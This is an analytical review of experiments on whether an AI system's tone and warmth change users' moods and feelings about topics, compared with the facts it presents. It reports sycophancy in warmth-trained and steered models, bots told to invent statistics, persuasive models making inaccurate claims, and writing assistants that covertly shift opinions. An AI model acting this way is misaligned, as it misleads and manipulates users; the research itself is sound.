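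1. Chance decided whether each person first saw a happy picture, a distressing picture or none. The happy picture showed a healthy polar bear and her cubs on clean snow. The distressing one showed a starving bear and her cubs among rubbish. The researchers had made both with an AI image generator.
2. The person chatted for three minutes with either an optimistic bot, which stressed a bright future for wildlife, or a pessimistic one, which stressed a bleak future.
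3. The person imagined having €10 to spare and decided how much to give to the charity. With another imaginary €10, they chose how to divide the money between this charity and their favourite one.
4. Finally, the person answered questions about the bot, the charity and their own feelings.

In earlier tests, 50 people rated the happy picture an average of 8.79 on a nine-point scale of pleasantness, and the distressing one 1.65. Only 13 people tested the bots, but they also noticed the difference in attitude.

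People who talked to the optimistic bot trusted it more, thought it more competent and better intentioned, and saw less risk in using it. They also felt closer to it and reported more positive feelings during the chat. But they did not give significantly more to the charity. The average amounts for each combination follow from the study's regression results:

| | No picture | Happy picture | Distressing picture |
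|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic bot | €6.27 | €5.24 | €4.76 |
| Pessimistic bot | €5.27 | €5.12 | €4.07 |

Overall, people gave €5.42 after talking to the optimistic bot and €4.82 after talking to the pessimistic one. The difference of 60 cents, or about 0.17 standard deviations, could be due to chance (p = .08), but the study can't rule out a real effect of that size. An experiment would need roughly 570 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting such an effect, and this one had about 172 in each.

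Surprisingly, people who saw no picture gave the most, about €5.77 on average, compared with €5.18 after the happy picture and €4.42 after the distressing one. They also reported the most empathy. However, for both donations and empathy, the only two groups that differed significantly were those who saw no picture and those who saw the distressing one. The pictures did not significantly affect how people divided the second €10 between two charities.

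Genç and colleagues propose that the pictures reduced donations by reducing empathy. But people answered the empathy questions after deciding how much to give, so those who gave little may have reported less empathy to justify it. Most of the questions were also about how well people could take the perspective of the charity and its organisers, and only one of the five listed was about feeling sorry for the animals.

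The bots' messages didn't contain the same facts either, since one bot predicted a bright future and the other a bleak one. The researchers had also told both bots to invent statistics and other details when they lacked information, so even two people with the same bot could have been told different things. The study is therefore evidence that a bot's attitude can change how people see the bot, but it can't show whether style alone changed their feelings about wildlife.

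### Why more emotional material had less effect

Genç and colleagues offer several explanations for why their results differed from earlier research they cite, in which distressing pictures increased donations. The earlier research seems to fit the natural expectation that a gloomy message would move people more with a sad picture than without one.

People may have felt the picture was meant to manipulate them and resisted, which psychologists call *reactance*. Among people who talked to the pessimistic bot, those who had seen the starving bear used fewer sad words in their messages than those who had seen no picture, which may support this explanation. The people who saw no picture may have let themselves be sad because nothing had put them on their guard. But the researchers didn't ask people whether they felt manipulated, and a person can use fewer sad words for many other reasons.

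The pictures may also have seemed fake or overused. Polar bears are common in environmental campaigns, and viewers who recognised the pictures as AI-generated may have trusted the charity less. The pictures had no significant effect on trust in the bot, but that does not rule out an effect on trust in the charity.

Another possibility is that people who saw no picture imagined their own. The charity worked for wildlife in general, so one person could think of hedgehogs and another of elephants. For some people, a picture of polar bears may have replaced an animal they cared about with one they cared about less. This would explain why even the happy picture seemed to reduce donations, if that difference is real.

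The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, partly because it had no neutral picture. The group without a picture saw neither the emotional scene nor a pop-up window before the chat. A plain photograph of a polar bear standing on ice would have separated the effect of the scene from that of the pop-up. If people gave as little after the plain photograph as after the distressing one, the picture's emotional content would be an unlikely cause.

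The result could also be due to chance. Each combination of bot and picture was tested on fewer than 60 people, and the money was imaginary, so people had little reason to think hard about the amount. One such study is not enough to conclude that emotional pictures generally backfire.

A test with the wind farm could avoid some of these problems. Researchers could give four groups the same answer. Three groups would also see a photograph of the same turbines, each with a different background (a sunrise, a storm cloud or an ordinary grey sky), and the fourth would see no photograph. The researchers could then ask whether people thought someone had chosen the picture to sway them.

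## The assistant's warmth and the user's mood

An assistant can open with "Great question!", sympathise with a worried user or add a joke. These touches don't describe the topic, so they are unlikely to change feelings about wind farms the way "loom" or a graveyard metaphor might. They could still affect those feelings indirectly, by making the user like the assistant or improving the user's mood.

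### From the assistant or the mood to the topic

Carla, who liked the assistant, might come to like the turbines too. In the conditioning experiments, people came to prefer cars that appeared with pleasant sounds, and a pleasant assistant that often talks about wind power could have a similar effect. But Carla might also trust the assistant more because she likes it, and so believe more of what it tells her about noise and rent. Her feelings about the turbines would then change because her beliefs had changed, and that doesn't count as affective influence.

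Ben's good mood could affect his view of the turbines if he mistakes its cause. When someone asks how he feels about them, he may notice that he feels good and assume that the turbines are the reason. Psychologists call this *misattribution*. In a classic experiment from Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore's *Mood, Misattribution, and Judgments of Well-Being* (1983), interviewers telephoned people on sunny or rainy days and asked how satisfied they were with their lives. People reported more satisfaction on sunny days, but the difference largely disappeared if the interviewer had first drawn their attention to the weather. Schwarz and Clore concluded that people use their mood as information about their lives unless they see that it has another cause.

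Later research has cast doubt on this result. Lucas and Lawless (2013), in *Does Life Seem Better on a Sunny Day?*, compared daily weather with the life satisfaction of more than a million Americans. Most kinds of weather made no difference, and the remaining effects were tiny. Weather may simply have little effect on mood, but Yap and colleagues (2017) tested the influence of mood more directly in nine studies and generally found much weaker effects than the original study had. Mood might still affect opinions about wind farms more than it affects ratings of life satisfaction, because most people already have some idea of how their life is going, while someone who has never thought about turbines has little besides a passing feeling to base an answer on.

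The possible routes lead to different predictions. Suppose a warm assistant lists mostly drawbacks of the wind farm, and a plain one lists the same drawbacks:

- If mood is responsible, users of the warm assistant should feel better about the turbines and also about an unrelated car park. Asking them first whether the chat had cheered them up should shrink the effect.
- If liking for the assistant spreads to whatever it discusses, they should feel better about the turbines but not about the car park.
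- If liking makes them trust the assistant, they should take the drawbacks more seriously and feel worse about the turbines.

### Warm models get more facts wrong

*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) gives a strong reason not to treat the obvious experiment, comparing a model trained to be warmer with the original, as a test of style. The two models may also differ in accuracy and sycophancy.

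The researchers started with 3,667 ChatGPT answers from 1,617 real conversations. They instructed GPT-4o to rewrite each answer in a warmer style while keeping its exact meaning and factual accuracy. They then trained five models on the rewritten answers, and people rated the new models' answers as warmer than the original models'. The researchers then asked both versions of each model questions with answers they could check.

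| Type of question | Rise in wrong answers after warmth training (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | 8.6 |
| Common falsehoods | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories and disinformation | 5.4 |
| Trivia | 4.9 |

On average, warmth training raised the chance of a wrong answer by 7.4 percentage points. The increase was 11.9 points when the user's message expressed sadness. Warm models were also more prone to *sycophancy*, or agreeing with users even when the users are wrong. When users stated a false belief along with the question, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than that of the original models.

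A summary by the Oxford Internet Institute, also titled *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), gives the example of the myth that coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models reject the myth, but a warm one might say it is "fascinating how it can sometimes provide relief".

Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations:

- The training might have damaged the models in general. But warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest model, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often.
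- Warm answers were shorter, at 734 characters on average compared with 877. Adjusting for length reduced the rise in errors only slightly, to 7.0 points.
- Any retraining might have caused errors. The researchers therefore trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. These models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower.

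The comparison with cold training is the most convincing, although the warm and cold answers may have differed in more than warmth. The researchers also tried instructing three models to be warm, which caused similar but smaller and less consistent problems.

The study measured only the models' answers, so it provides no evidence about users' moods or their feelings towards the assistant or a topic. The researchers tried to keep the facts in the training examples the same, but the trained models still gave different facts when they answered new questions. For example, a resident might write that she is feeling low and thinks the turbines will make her ill. A warm model is more likely than the original to agree with her. If she then dislikes the turbines more, the likely reason is what the model told her rather than how kindly it said it. A comparison between a warm model and its original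 therefore tests differences in their claims as well as their style.

### A friendly guide and a direct one

Most experiments on tone change it by instructing the model, which requires no retraining. In *Mind the Style*, Derner, Kučera and colleagues (2026) gave 312 Americans a map of an unfamiliar city and a chatbot called NAVI to help them find their embassy. They randomly assigned each person a version of NAVI that was either friendly and encouraging or brief and direct. Another 158 people followed written directions without a chatbot.

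People were more satisfied with the conversation when NAVI was friendly. On a scale from 19 to 133, they rated it 101.9 on average, compared with 95.9 for the direct version (effect size 0.36). They were also more likely to find the embassy (76% compared with 62%). People with written directions did best, so the friendly tone may have made up for some of the trouble of using a chatbot.

These were feelings about the conversation. The researchers didn't ask about mood or feelings towards the city, the natural topic to ask about. The two versions also differed in more than tone. Friendly NAVI repeated instructions when people seemed confused and sometimes remarked on nearby landmarks. The remarks weren't meant to help with the route, but the repetition could easily explain why more people found the embassy. People may also have been more satisfied because they felt more confident about where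 they were going.

### Jokes about student debt

Okoso, Yang and Baba (2025), in *Do Expressions Change Decisions?*, tested tone on the kind of topic for which affective influence would matter. They asked 338 people for their views on questions such as whether zoos should exist and whether students should have to wear uniforms. Each person answered the same five questions three times:

1. They first answered without reading anything.
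2. They answered again after reading an AI-generated argument in favour, written in a neutral tone.
3. They answered a third time after reading the argument in a tone that chance had assigned to them: neutral again, formal, authoritative, casual or humorous.

Each time, they rated their agreement, confidence and knowledge of the topic from 1 to 7. Between the second and third rounds, tone affected changes in agreement (p = .002) and confidence (p = .046), but not in how much people thought they knew (p = .47). For agreement, the humorous group differed from the neutral, formal and authoritative groups.

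The change in attitude could have come with a change in belief that people's ratings of their own knowledge didn't capture. Someone who thought a policy "can" work may come to believe that it "will" work, and still rate their knowledge of the topic as 4 out of 7. The rewritten arguments differed in this way. In one argument, cancelling student debt "can reduce financial stress" in the neutral version and "will decisively reduce" it in the authoritative version. The humorous version compared debt relief to a spa day, which might have made the argument seem less serious and therefore less credible.

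Everyone read the neutral version first, but one group then read it again, which shows how much answers change through repetition alone and makes the fixed order less of a problem. People could still see the tone change, and some commented on it. Among 179 people who noticed the change and gave a relevant answer, 88 thought it hadn't affected their decisions and 74 thought it had. A user who only ever sees one tone might react differently.

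The researchers measured attitudes, not mood or feelings about a topic. Another of their experiments came closer to measuring feelings about a topic by asking 292 people how much they wanted to watch invented films advertised in different tones. Tone had no significant overall effect (p = .18), but older people tended to lower their ratings after a romantic advertisement and raise them after a formal one (correlations of −0.31 and 0.31). In a third experiment, 215 people predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend, and the tone of the AI's explanation had no detectable overall effect on how much they changed their predictions.

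### The same arguments with praise and emojis

Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, controlled the content more tightly. They invented a city that was planning a flood barrier and told 407 people in the United Kingdom that experts had recommended setting money aside for its risks. Participants decided whether to approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then talked to an assistant that argued against the experts and answered both questions again.

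The assistant had the same list of arguments in every condition. In the warm version, it greeted people, praised their questions and used emojis. In the personalised version, it explained the arguments with comparisons from the person's job, studies or hobbies. Some people got both and some got neither.

The plain assistant was the most persuasive. Users' confidence in the experts fell about 7 points less when the assistant was only warm or only personalised than when it was plain. The assistant that was both warm and personalised was almost as persuasive as the plain one, and the 3.6-point difference could be due to chance. Style had no detectable effect on people's decisions. In every condition, 54% to 60% of those who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation.

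This is some of the best evidence on whether liking for an assistant spreads to its message, and it doesn't support the idea. People noticed the warmth, but it didn't significantly increase their emotional trust in the assistant or their trust in its competence. The researchers also found no sign that warmth affected persuasion through trust. Among people with similar trust in the assistant's competence, those who reported more emotional trust moved less towards its position. However, people answered the trust questions after making their decision, so the decision may have affected their trust. Trust and persuasion also differed with the charity chatbot, where people trusted the optimistic version more but didn't give significantly more money.

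The experiment provides only limited evidence for the drop in persuasion. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of warmth, it needed the effect to be about a third larger than the one it found, so a repeat could easily miss an effect of that size. When the researchers adjusted for the length and readability of the answers, the separate effects of warmth and personalisation were no longer significant. People also rated the plain assistant's warmth at 4.49 on a seven-point scale, so the experiment compared a fairly warm assistant with a very warm one.

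The researchers measured how people felt about the assistant, how confident they were in the experts, and what they decided, but not how they felt about the flood barrier. Someone could lose confidence in the experts' figures and still find the barrier reassuring.

### Happier after talking about hurt feelings

Mood is the other possible route, and conversations with a chatbot seem to be associated with better moods. In *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence*, Heffner, Qin and colleagues (2025) had 334 Americans talk to a GPT-4 chatbot about three personal topics, such as gratitude, guilt or depression. Another 193 people wrote short journal entries on the same range of topics. After each conversation or entry, people rated their current happiness from 0 to 100.

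People were happier after chatting than after journaling for nine of the twelve topics that both groups covered. Chatting's advantage grew by about 1.4 points with each step down the list from the happiest topic, gratitude, to the unhappiest, hurt feelings.

The researchers then had GPT-4 score the emotional tone of every message from 0 (very negative) to 10 (very positive). The chatbot was more positive than the user in 90% of cases. When the chatbot's message was one unit more positive, the user's next message was 0.35 units more positive, after adjusting for the tone of the user's previous message. The user's tone predicted the tone of the chatbot's next message with the same coefficient. Heffner and colleagues suggest that people discussing negative topics gradually took on the chatbot's positive tone and became happier as a result.

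That is plausible, but the correlation doesn't establish it, because the chatbot's positivity wasn't randomized. The user and the chatbot may both have been responding to the same events. If a user described a painful argument between friends and then how they made up, both sides' messages would become more cheerful. People who begin at an emotional extreme may also drift back towards their usual state whatever the chatbot writes. Consistent with this, users' messages became more positive on negative topics and slightly less positive on pleasant ones. Even if the chatbot did cheer people up, it may have done so with good advice, which is part of an answer's content rather than its style.

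The comparison with journaling has similar limits. The two groups were separate samples, with average ages of 37 and 45, and women made up 62% of one and 43% of the other. People spent about a minute on each journal entry but about five on each conversation, so chatting gave those who had just recalled something painful more time to recover. People's first messages to the chatbot closely resembled the journal entries in length, tone and meaning, which makes it less likely that the groups differed greatly from the start. But the comparison still can't separate the effect of the chatbot's tone from those of time, attention and advice.

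The study measured users' mood, not their feelings about the topics. A person may feel happier after telling a chatbot about a colleague's cruel remark but still find the remark just as hurtful.

### Turning the warmth up and down

To learn whether tone causes these changes, researchers have to vary it at random. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, did this with a *steering vector*, a list of numbers added to a model's internal calculations to push its behaviour in a certain direction. They trained the vector on pairs of answers, one that tried to build a personal relationship with the user and one that avoided doing so. They could add or subtract the vector at full or half strength, or leave it out, which gave five versions of the same model, from sociable to cold. In simulated tests at high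 strength, requests such as "act more like a tool" barely changed the steered model's behaviour, while models that had only been given instructions changed a lot.

About 2,000 British adults talked to one of the five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Chance also decided whether they discussed personal and emotional matters or government policy. The table compares the two relationship-seeking versions with the two relationship-avoiding ones on 100-point scales:

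| What people rated | Difference (points) | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | +7.4 | Feelings about the assistant |
| How likeable the AI was | +5.4 | Feelings about the assistant |
| How helpful the AI was | +0.2 (not significant) | Judgment of the assistant |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 | Feelings about the assistant |
| How positive they felt after a conversation | +2.5 | Mood |

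People liked the moderately sociable version most and reacted less well to the most sociable one. In the first session, they found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the others, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. The effect of these versions on mood also faded, and after four weeks they had made no detectable difference to people's emotional or social health. An experiment with a single conversation would therefore have exaggerated how much people liked a sociable assistant in the long run.

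The 2.5-point effect on mood is good evidence that an assistant's manner can change how people feel, but it is small. If each extra point of mood raised a person's feelings about wind farms by 0.3 points, a figure invented for illustration, those feelings would rise by 0.75 points. That is smaller than the one-point tilt that would take about 9,800 people in each group to detect. So if mood does carry over to topics, a typical experiment would probably miss the effect.

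The study couldn't test this because it never measured mood and policy support for the same conversation. People rated their mood before and after emotional conversations, and their support for a policy before and after political ones. The paper focuses on attachment and wellbeing and gives no result for policy support.

Steering doesn't isolate style completely either. Most of the model's scores on standard tests stayed within 2–5% of normal at the strengths used with participants. But over a somewhat wider range, sycophancy rose steadily as the vector's strength increased, from 37% at one extreme to 89% at the other. People may have liked the sociable versions partly because those versions agreed with them. Ibrahim and colleagues found the same problem with warmth training, but here it arises without retraining the model.

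### When the topic is AI itself

When the topic is AI, users' feelings about the assistant are hard to separate from their feelings about the topic. Someone who enjoys talking to ChatGPT might come to feel better about AI in general, just as meeting one friendly dentist might make a person less wary of dentists.

*How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions* (2026) tested this in a two-week experiment with 52 people recruited at a university in Singapore. Participants spent five evenings chatting with ChatGPT as they would with a friend, after giving it a standard instruction to be friendly, and another five evenings writing in a journal. They did these in a random order, with two days off in between. At the end of each week, they answered questions about AI and their own wellbeing.

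Participants' overall attitude to AI was almost the same after both weeks, at 3.37 out of 5 after chatting and 3.40 after journaling. The Bayes factor was about 6 in favour of no difference. A large benefit from chatting is also unlikely, since the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is equivalent to about 2.5 points on a 100-point scale. Trust in AI, ratings of its likeability, and participants' positive and negative moods didn't differ significantly either.

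People did perceive the technology differently. They rated its empathy at 67.8 out of 100 after chatting and 51.6 after journaling, and it also seemed slightly more alive to them after chatting. If these ratings reflect beliefs about what AI can do, then beliefs changed while overall attitude did not, which is the opposite of affective influence. However, some of the gap may have come from the empathy questions, which included "The system understood my intentions", an odd question for people who had spent the week writing in a Word document.

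The lack of a change in attitude is also less informative than it looks. The researchers took no measurements before the first week, so they could compare the two weeks but couldn't tell whether either had changed anyone's views. About half of the participants chatted first, and any lasting improvement in their attitude would have raised their scores after journaling too. The attitude scale combined thoughts, feelings and willingness to use AI, so a change in feelings alone might have been hard to detect. The experiment also compared friendly chats with journaling rather than with chats in a plain style, so it couldn't isolate the effect of the friendly style.

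Kirk and colleagues compared styles and found changes in what people believed about AI. After four weeks, people who had talked to relationship-seeking versions thought AI assistants seemed more conscious (by 11 points) and were more inclined to believe that AI really is conscious and has feelings (by 5 points). Among people who had only one session, the difference in this belief was under a point a month later and could be due to chance.

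But those versions were relationship-seeking partly because they expressed emotions and claimed to have had experiences of their own. A user who hears such claims for a month may come to believe them, whether or not they are true, so any effect on the user might not come from style alone. A fair test of style would need a friendly assistant that greets people kindly and takes an interest in their day without suggesting that it has emotions or experiences of its own.

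## Information as the rival explanation

An assistant may change how people see wind farms simply by giving them information about wind farms. On this rival view, when a conversation changes attitudes, the facts that an AI system presents cause most of the change, and its style causes little. An assistant would then move people further by adding relevant claims than by changing its style. The "rise" and "loom" answers should leave readers with much the same attitude, because they contain the same five claims.

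### More claims, larger effects

The largest experiments on AI persuasion support this view. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which British adults discussed politics with one of 19 language models, yielding 76,977 responses on 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement with statements about a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, chatted for about nine minutes with a model that was trying to persuade them, and then rated the statements again. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

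The model received one of eight sets of instructions, chosen at random. The basic instruction was only to be as persuasive as possible. The "information" instructions were to present plenty of facts and evidence. Others were to tell stories, to show that other people agreed, to connect the issue with the person's moral values (*moral reframing*), or to ask about the person's views and listen before arguing (*deep canvassing*).

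The information instructions moved agreement by 10.60 points compared with the control group, and the basic instructions moved it by 8.34. The next-best instructions beat the basic ones by only 1.37 points. Moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse than the basic instructions, although campaigners use both because they expect them to work better than a list of facts.

Between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later. A passing mood is unlikely to explain a change that lasts that long.

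### What one claim is worth

Hackenburg and colleagues also measured *information density*, the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation. One version of GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims per conversation with the information instructions and fewer than 10 with the others. Across the eight sets of instructions, each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. The correlation between claims and persuasion was 0.76, but its strength is very uncertain because the 95% interval ran from 0.05 to 0.99.

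The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion between the study's conditions. That helps explain why some conversations persuaded people more than others, but it leaves most of the average effect unexplained. The average conversation contained 5.6 claims and moved agreement by 9.4 points. At 0.30 points per claim, those claims would account for only 1.7 points.

The calculation does not show that style accounts for the other 7.7. The first few claims may have more effect than later ones, and an argument that nobody could fact-check, such as an appeal to fairness, is still part of an answer's content. But the calculation leaves more room for other influences than the comparison between instructions suggests.

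The extra claims were often wrong. Under the information instructions, that version of GPT-4o made claims that were accurate 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other instructions. The inaccuracy matters a great deal for the public, but it doesn't support affective influence, because a person who accepts a false claim has still changed a belief.

The researchers randomly assigned the instructions, not the number of claims. A model that follows the information instructions probably also sounds different, since a reply full of figures can seem confident and expert. The figures may have impressed some people who didn't take in what they meant. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of learning 25 facts from the effect of the model seeming knowledgeable.

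### The same instructions with newer models

The advantage of information may also depend on the model. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models in two experiments with 19,145 people, on the US minimum wage and on whether illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. The first experiment used exactly the same information instructions as Hackenburg and colleagues and found no overall advantage over plain instructions to persuade.

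The second experiment had the same overall result, with large differences between models. The table shows how many more people took the chatbot's side than in the control group, in percentage points:

| Model | Plain instructions | Information instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

The gains for Claude and Grok are small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates. The drop for GPT-5 is harder to dismiss because an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, showed a similar drop in the first experiment.

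Chen and colleagues then had GPT-5.2 rate 4,790 of the conversations for ten persuasion strategies. Citing named sources and numbers was unrelated to how much people changed their minds. Suggesting something the person could do, such as calling a representative, was associated with more change, and rebutting the person's position was associated with less.

These are correlations, and the causation could easily run the other way. A model may suggest calling a representative because the person is already persuaded, and it has more to rebut when someone keeps disagreeing. The results are a good reason to doubt that more facts always persuade people more. They aren't evidence that style persuades people instead, since the plain instructions also produced more appeals to moral values, which is a difference in content.

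### Why agreement says little about feelings

All of these experiments measured agreement with policies rather than feelings, so they can miss most of a change in feelings. Suppose a resident's agreement depends 80% on what she expects the wind farm to do and 20% on how she feels about it. If a change of wording raised her feelings by 5 points and left her expectations alone, her agreement would rise by 1 point. Four new facts, at 0.30 points each, would raise it by 1.2 points. A researcher who looked only at agreement would conclude that the wording hardly mattered, although it had changed her feelings considerably. These shares are invented, and the true ones probably vary a lot between topics.

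Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants to explain their attitude in writing before the conversation, which may also have led them to base their next rating on reasons rather than feelings. Policies on public sector pay or mortgage rates also seem less likely to stir strong feelings than a turbine behind the house.

The evidence for the information view is therefore strong for attitudes to policies, but it hardly bears on whether style changes topic feelings.

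### Signing a real petition

Attitudes are also a poor guide to what people do. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), 14,779 British adults took part in two experiments using real petitions on subjects such as facial recognition, child poverty and the treatment of mother pigs. Each person talked either to a model that tried to get them to sign or to one that discussed a neutral topic such as recycling. To sign, people had to enter their name and email address and agree to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition.

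The persuasive conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The researchers also asked people how far they supported the petition and how much they had learned from the conversation. They then compared the averages across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, and across eight persuasion strategies in the second:

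| Correlation across conditions | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Learning and the effect on support | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Learning and the effect on signing | −0.15 | −0.16 |
| Effect on support and effect on signing | 0.05 | 0.18 |

Where people felt they had learned more, their support for the petition increased more, which fits the earlier results on information. But they were no more likely to sign it, and the conditions that increased support the most weren't the ones that increased signing the most.

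There were too few conditions to estimate the correlations precisely. A correlation of 0.18 across eight strategies is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. The strategies also differed little in their effect on signing, which makes any correlation harder to detect. The second experiment's comparison between instructions is clearer. The information instructions were among the best at increasing support but the worst at getting people to sign.

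### The emotional strategy

One of the eight strategies, "Emotional Activation", comes closer to affective influence than anything in the earlier study. The model was instructed to arouse empathy and moral outrage by using vivid imagery, asking people to take someone else's perspective, and presenting the issue as an injustice.

The effects of the eight strategies on signing ranged from 16.2 points for information to 23.7 for a combination of all the others. Helping people plan when, where and how to sign came second, at 21.2, and leading them through a series of small commitments came third, at 20.6. Emotional Activation was one of the four strategies between 16.2 and 20.6 points. Those four must have averaged about 19 points if the groups were equally large, since the overall average was 19.7.

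Effects on support varied much more, from 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations, and some strategies produced no significant change. People also rated, from 0 to 100, how strongly they had experienced the state each strategy was meant to produce. They generally gave the highest rating to the state their own strategy targeted, so the emotional instructions seem to have stirred people's emotions.

This leaves room for influence through feelings. Someone who already supports a ban on cages for pigs could become more outraged about the cages and sign a petition, yet rate her support the same as before. The change would appear in her behaviour and emotions but not in her attitude.

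However, making a practical plan worked about as well as arousing outrage, and a plan needn't change anyone's feelings about pigs. The strategies may have worked mostly because of something they shared, such as several minutes with a chatbot that encouraged the person to sign. The control group had no such encouragement. People also rated their emotions after deciding whether to sign, and someone who has just signed a petition against cruelty may report more outrage than someone who hasn't.

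Hackenburg and colleagues explain the results using political scientists' distinction between *persuasion* (changing people's minds) and *mobilisation* (getting people to act on views they already hold). Their exploratory analyses support this, with effects on attitudes concentrated among people who hadn't supported the petition beforehand and effects on signing concentrated among people who had. The ceiling of the support scale, which leaves keen supporters little room to move up, didn't explain the difference.

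That explanation doesn't require a change in feelings, but it doesn't rule one out, since stronger feelings might help get supporters to act. To find out, researchers would have to ask people how they feel about the pigs themselves before the conversation, and again after it but before offering the petition. Even then, the emotional strategy wouldn't isolate style, because a model that vividly describes a sow unable to turn around in her cage also gives the person information about cages.

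### Suggestions for what to write

An AI system can also change attitudes without presenting an argument of its own. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users’ Views* (2023), Jakesch and colleagues had people write about whether social media is good for society. Some of them wrote with an assistant that suggested text favouring one side as they typed. The side it favoured affected both what people wrote and the views they reported in a survey afterwards.

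Later research on more contentious subjects produced similar results. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two experiments in which the attitudes of people who used a biased assistant moved towards its position. The 2,582 participants wrote about issues such as standardised tests, the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* reports that warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, didn't reduce the effect, which surprised the lead author, Sterling Williams-Ceci.

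Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, studied how this happens by interviewing 19 people while replaying each person's writing session, and by analysing records of 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment. Many interviewees had stopped developing their own ideas when a suggestion appeared and had asked themselves whether they agreed with it. One had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions about fake news and harassment because they "weren't wrong".

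Similarly, people in the records who saw at least one suggestion on a topic, such as addiction or loneliness, had 3.97 times the odds of writing about it. If 20% of people would have mentioned addiction anyway, that would raise the share to about 50%. For text people wrote themselves, the odds were 1.65 times as high, which would raise the share to about 29%.

Some of the influence must run from the writer to the assistant, because an assistant that continues a sentence about addiction will suggest more about addiction. But people were assigned assistants at random, and those with the critical one wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than people who wrote without suggestions. The assistant evidently changed which considerations people thought about. This is influence through the choice of content, as with AI summaries that cover only benefits or only harms.

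Content may not fully explain how an assistant changes users' attitudes. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that biased suggestions changed opinions more than ready-made arguments did. The likely reason is that people who accept a suggestion and add an example from their own lives partly persuade themselves, rather than that they respond to style.

Style was secondary in the interviews, though several people admired the suggestions' polished prose. One inferred from the vocabulary that the writer must have researched the subject, and so "kinda started believing in it". An assistant's style can thus make its information more persuasive by suggesting that the writer is knowledgeable, so style can matter even if the information view is right.

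### Harder to read but more persuasive

If people's feelings about an assistant spread to its topics, answers that people like less should be less persuasive. Xue, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Users’ Prompting Strategies and ChatGPT’s Contextual Adaptation Shape Conversational Information-Seeking Experiences*, found the opposite. They asked 937 American adults to use ChatGPT to find out about one of six topics, including COVID-19 vaccines, climate change and microplastics, and then scored the answers for *cognitive complexity*. The score depends on how often a text uses grammatical words such as articles, prepositions and pronouns, whose frequency tends to differ between analytical writing and casual talk.

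People who got more complex answers rated them lower in quality and found ChatGPT less likeable and less intelligent. Yet they ended up with more favourable attitudes on the issues, after adjusting for their initial attitudes. Depending on the topic, a more favourable attitude meant seeing vaccines or artificial sweeteners as safer, or seeing climate change or microplastics as a more serious problem.

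That mixture is hard to explain by mood or by liking for the assistant, since a reader who feels good should, if anything, worry less about microplastics. A more plausible explanation is that complex answers gave people more reasons, or made them think harder about the reasons they got. The questions about safety and seriousness also measured beliefs at least as much as feelings.

Xue and colleagues didn't randomise the complexity of the answers. ChatGPT gave more complex answers on controversial topics and to people who asked for sources or step-by-step reasoning. They adjusted for whether a topic was controversial, but people who ask for sources may differ in other ways from people who don't. More complex answers may also have contained more facts, and they didn't measure how many claims each answer made. The result is therefore weak evidence about style, though it gives another reason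 not to use ratings of an assistant as a substitute for measuring its influence.

### Persuasion prompts and ordinary answers

The information view has the better evidence on attitudes to policies. It also fits Yazan and colleagues' flood barrier experiment, in which the assistant used the same list of arguments throughout and was no more persuasive when it added praise and emojis.

But the large experiments compared persuasion strategies, which mix content and style. A model instructed to tell stories makes different claims from one instructed to cite evidence, so the gap between 10.60 and 8.34 points isn't a comparison of facts with style. None of the eight strategies in either large study was a change in wording alone, such as using "loom" instead of "rise".

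Language models could allow a cleaner comparison. Argyle and colleagues (2025) suggest using them to write many versions of an argument in a consistent tone, style and format, so that researchers can test the arguments alone. A test of affective influence needs to keep the arguments fixed and vary the style instead.

Everyday answers also differ from these conversations in their mix of facts, which could make style matter more. A model trying to persuade someone chooses facts that favour its side, so their effects add up, while a balanced answer includes facts on both sides. Suppose each claim moves a reader by 0.3 points. If an answer makes three claims for the wind farm and three against it, their effects cancel out, and a slant in the wording worth one point would decide which way the reader moves. In a persuasive conversation with 25 claims on the same side, the facts would move the reader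 by 7.5 points, and the extra point from wording would be hard to notice.

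## When influence on feelings is manipulation

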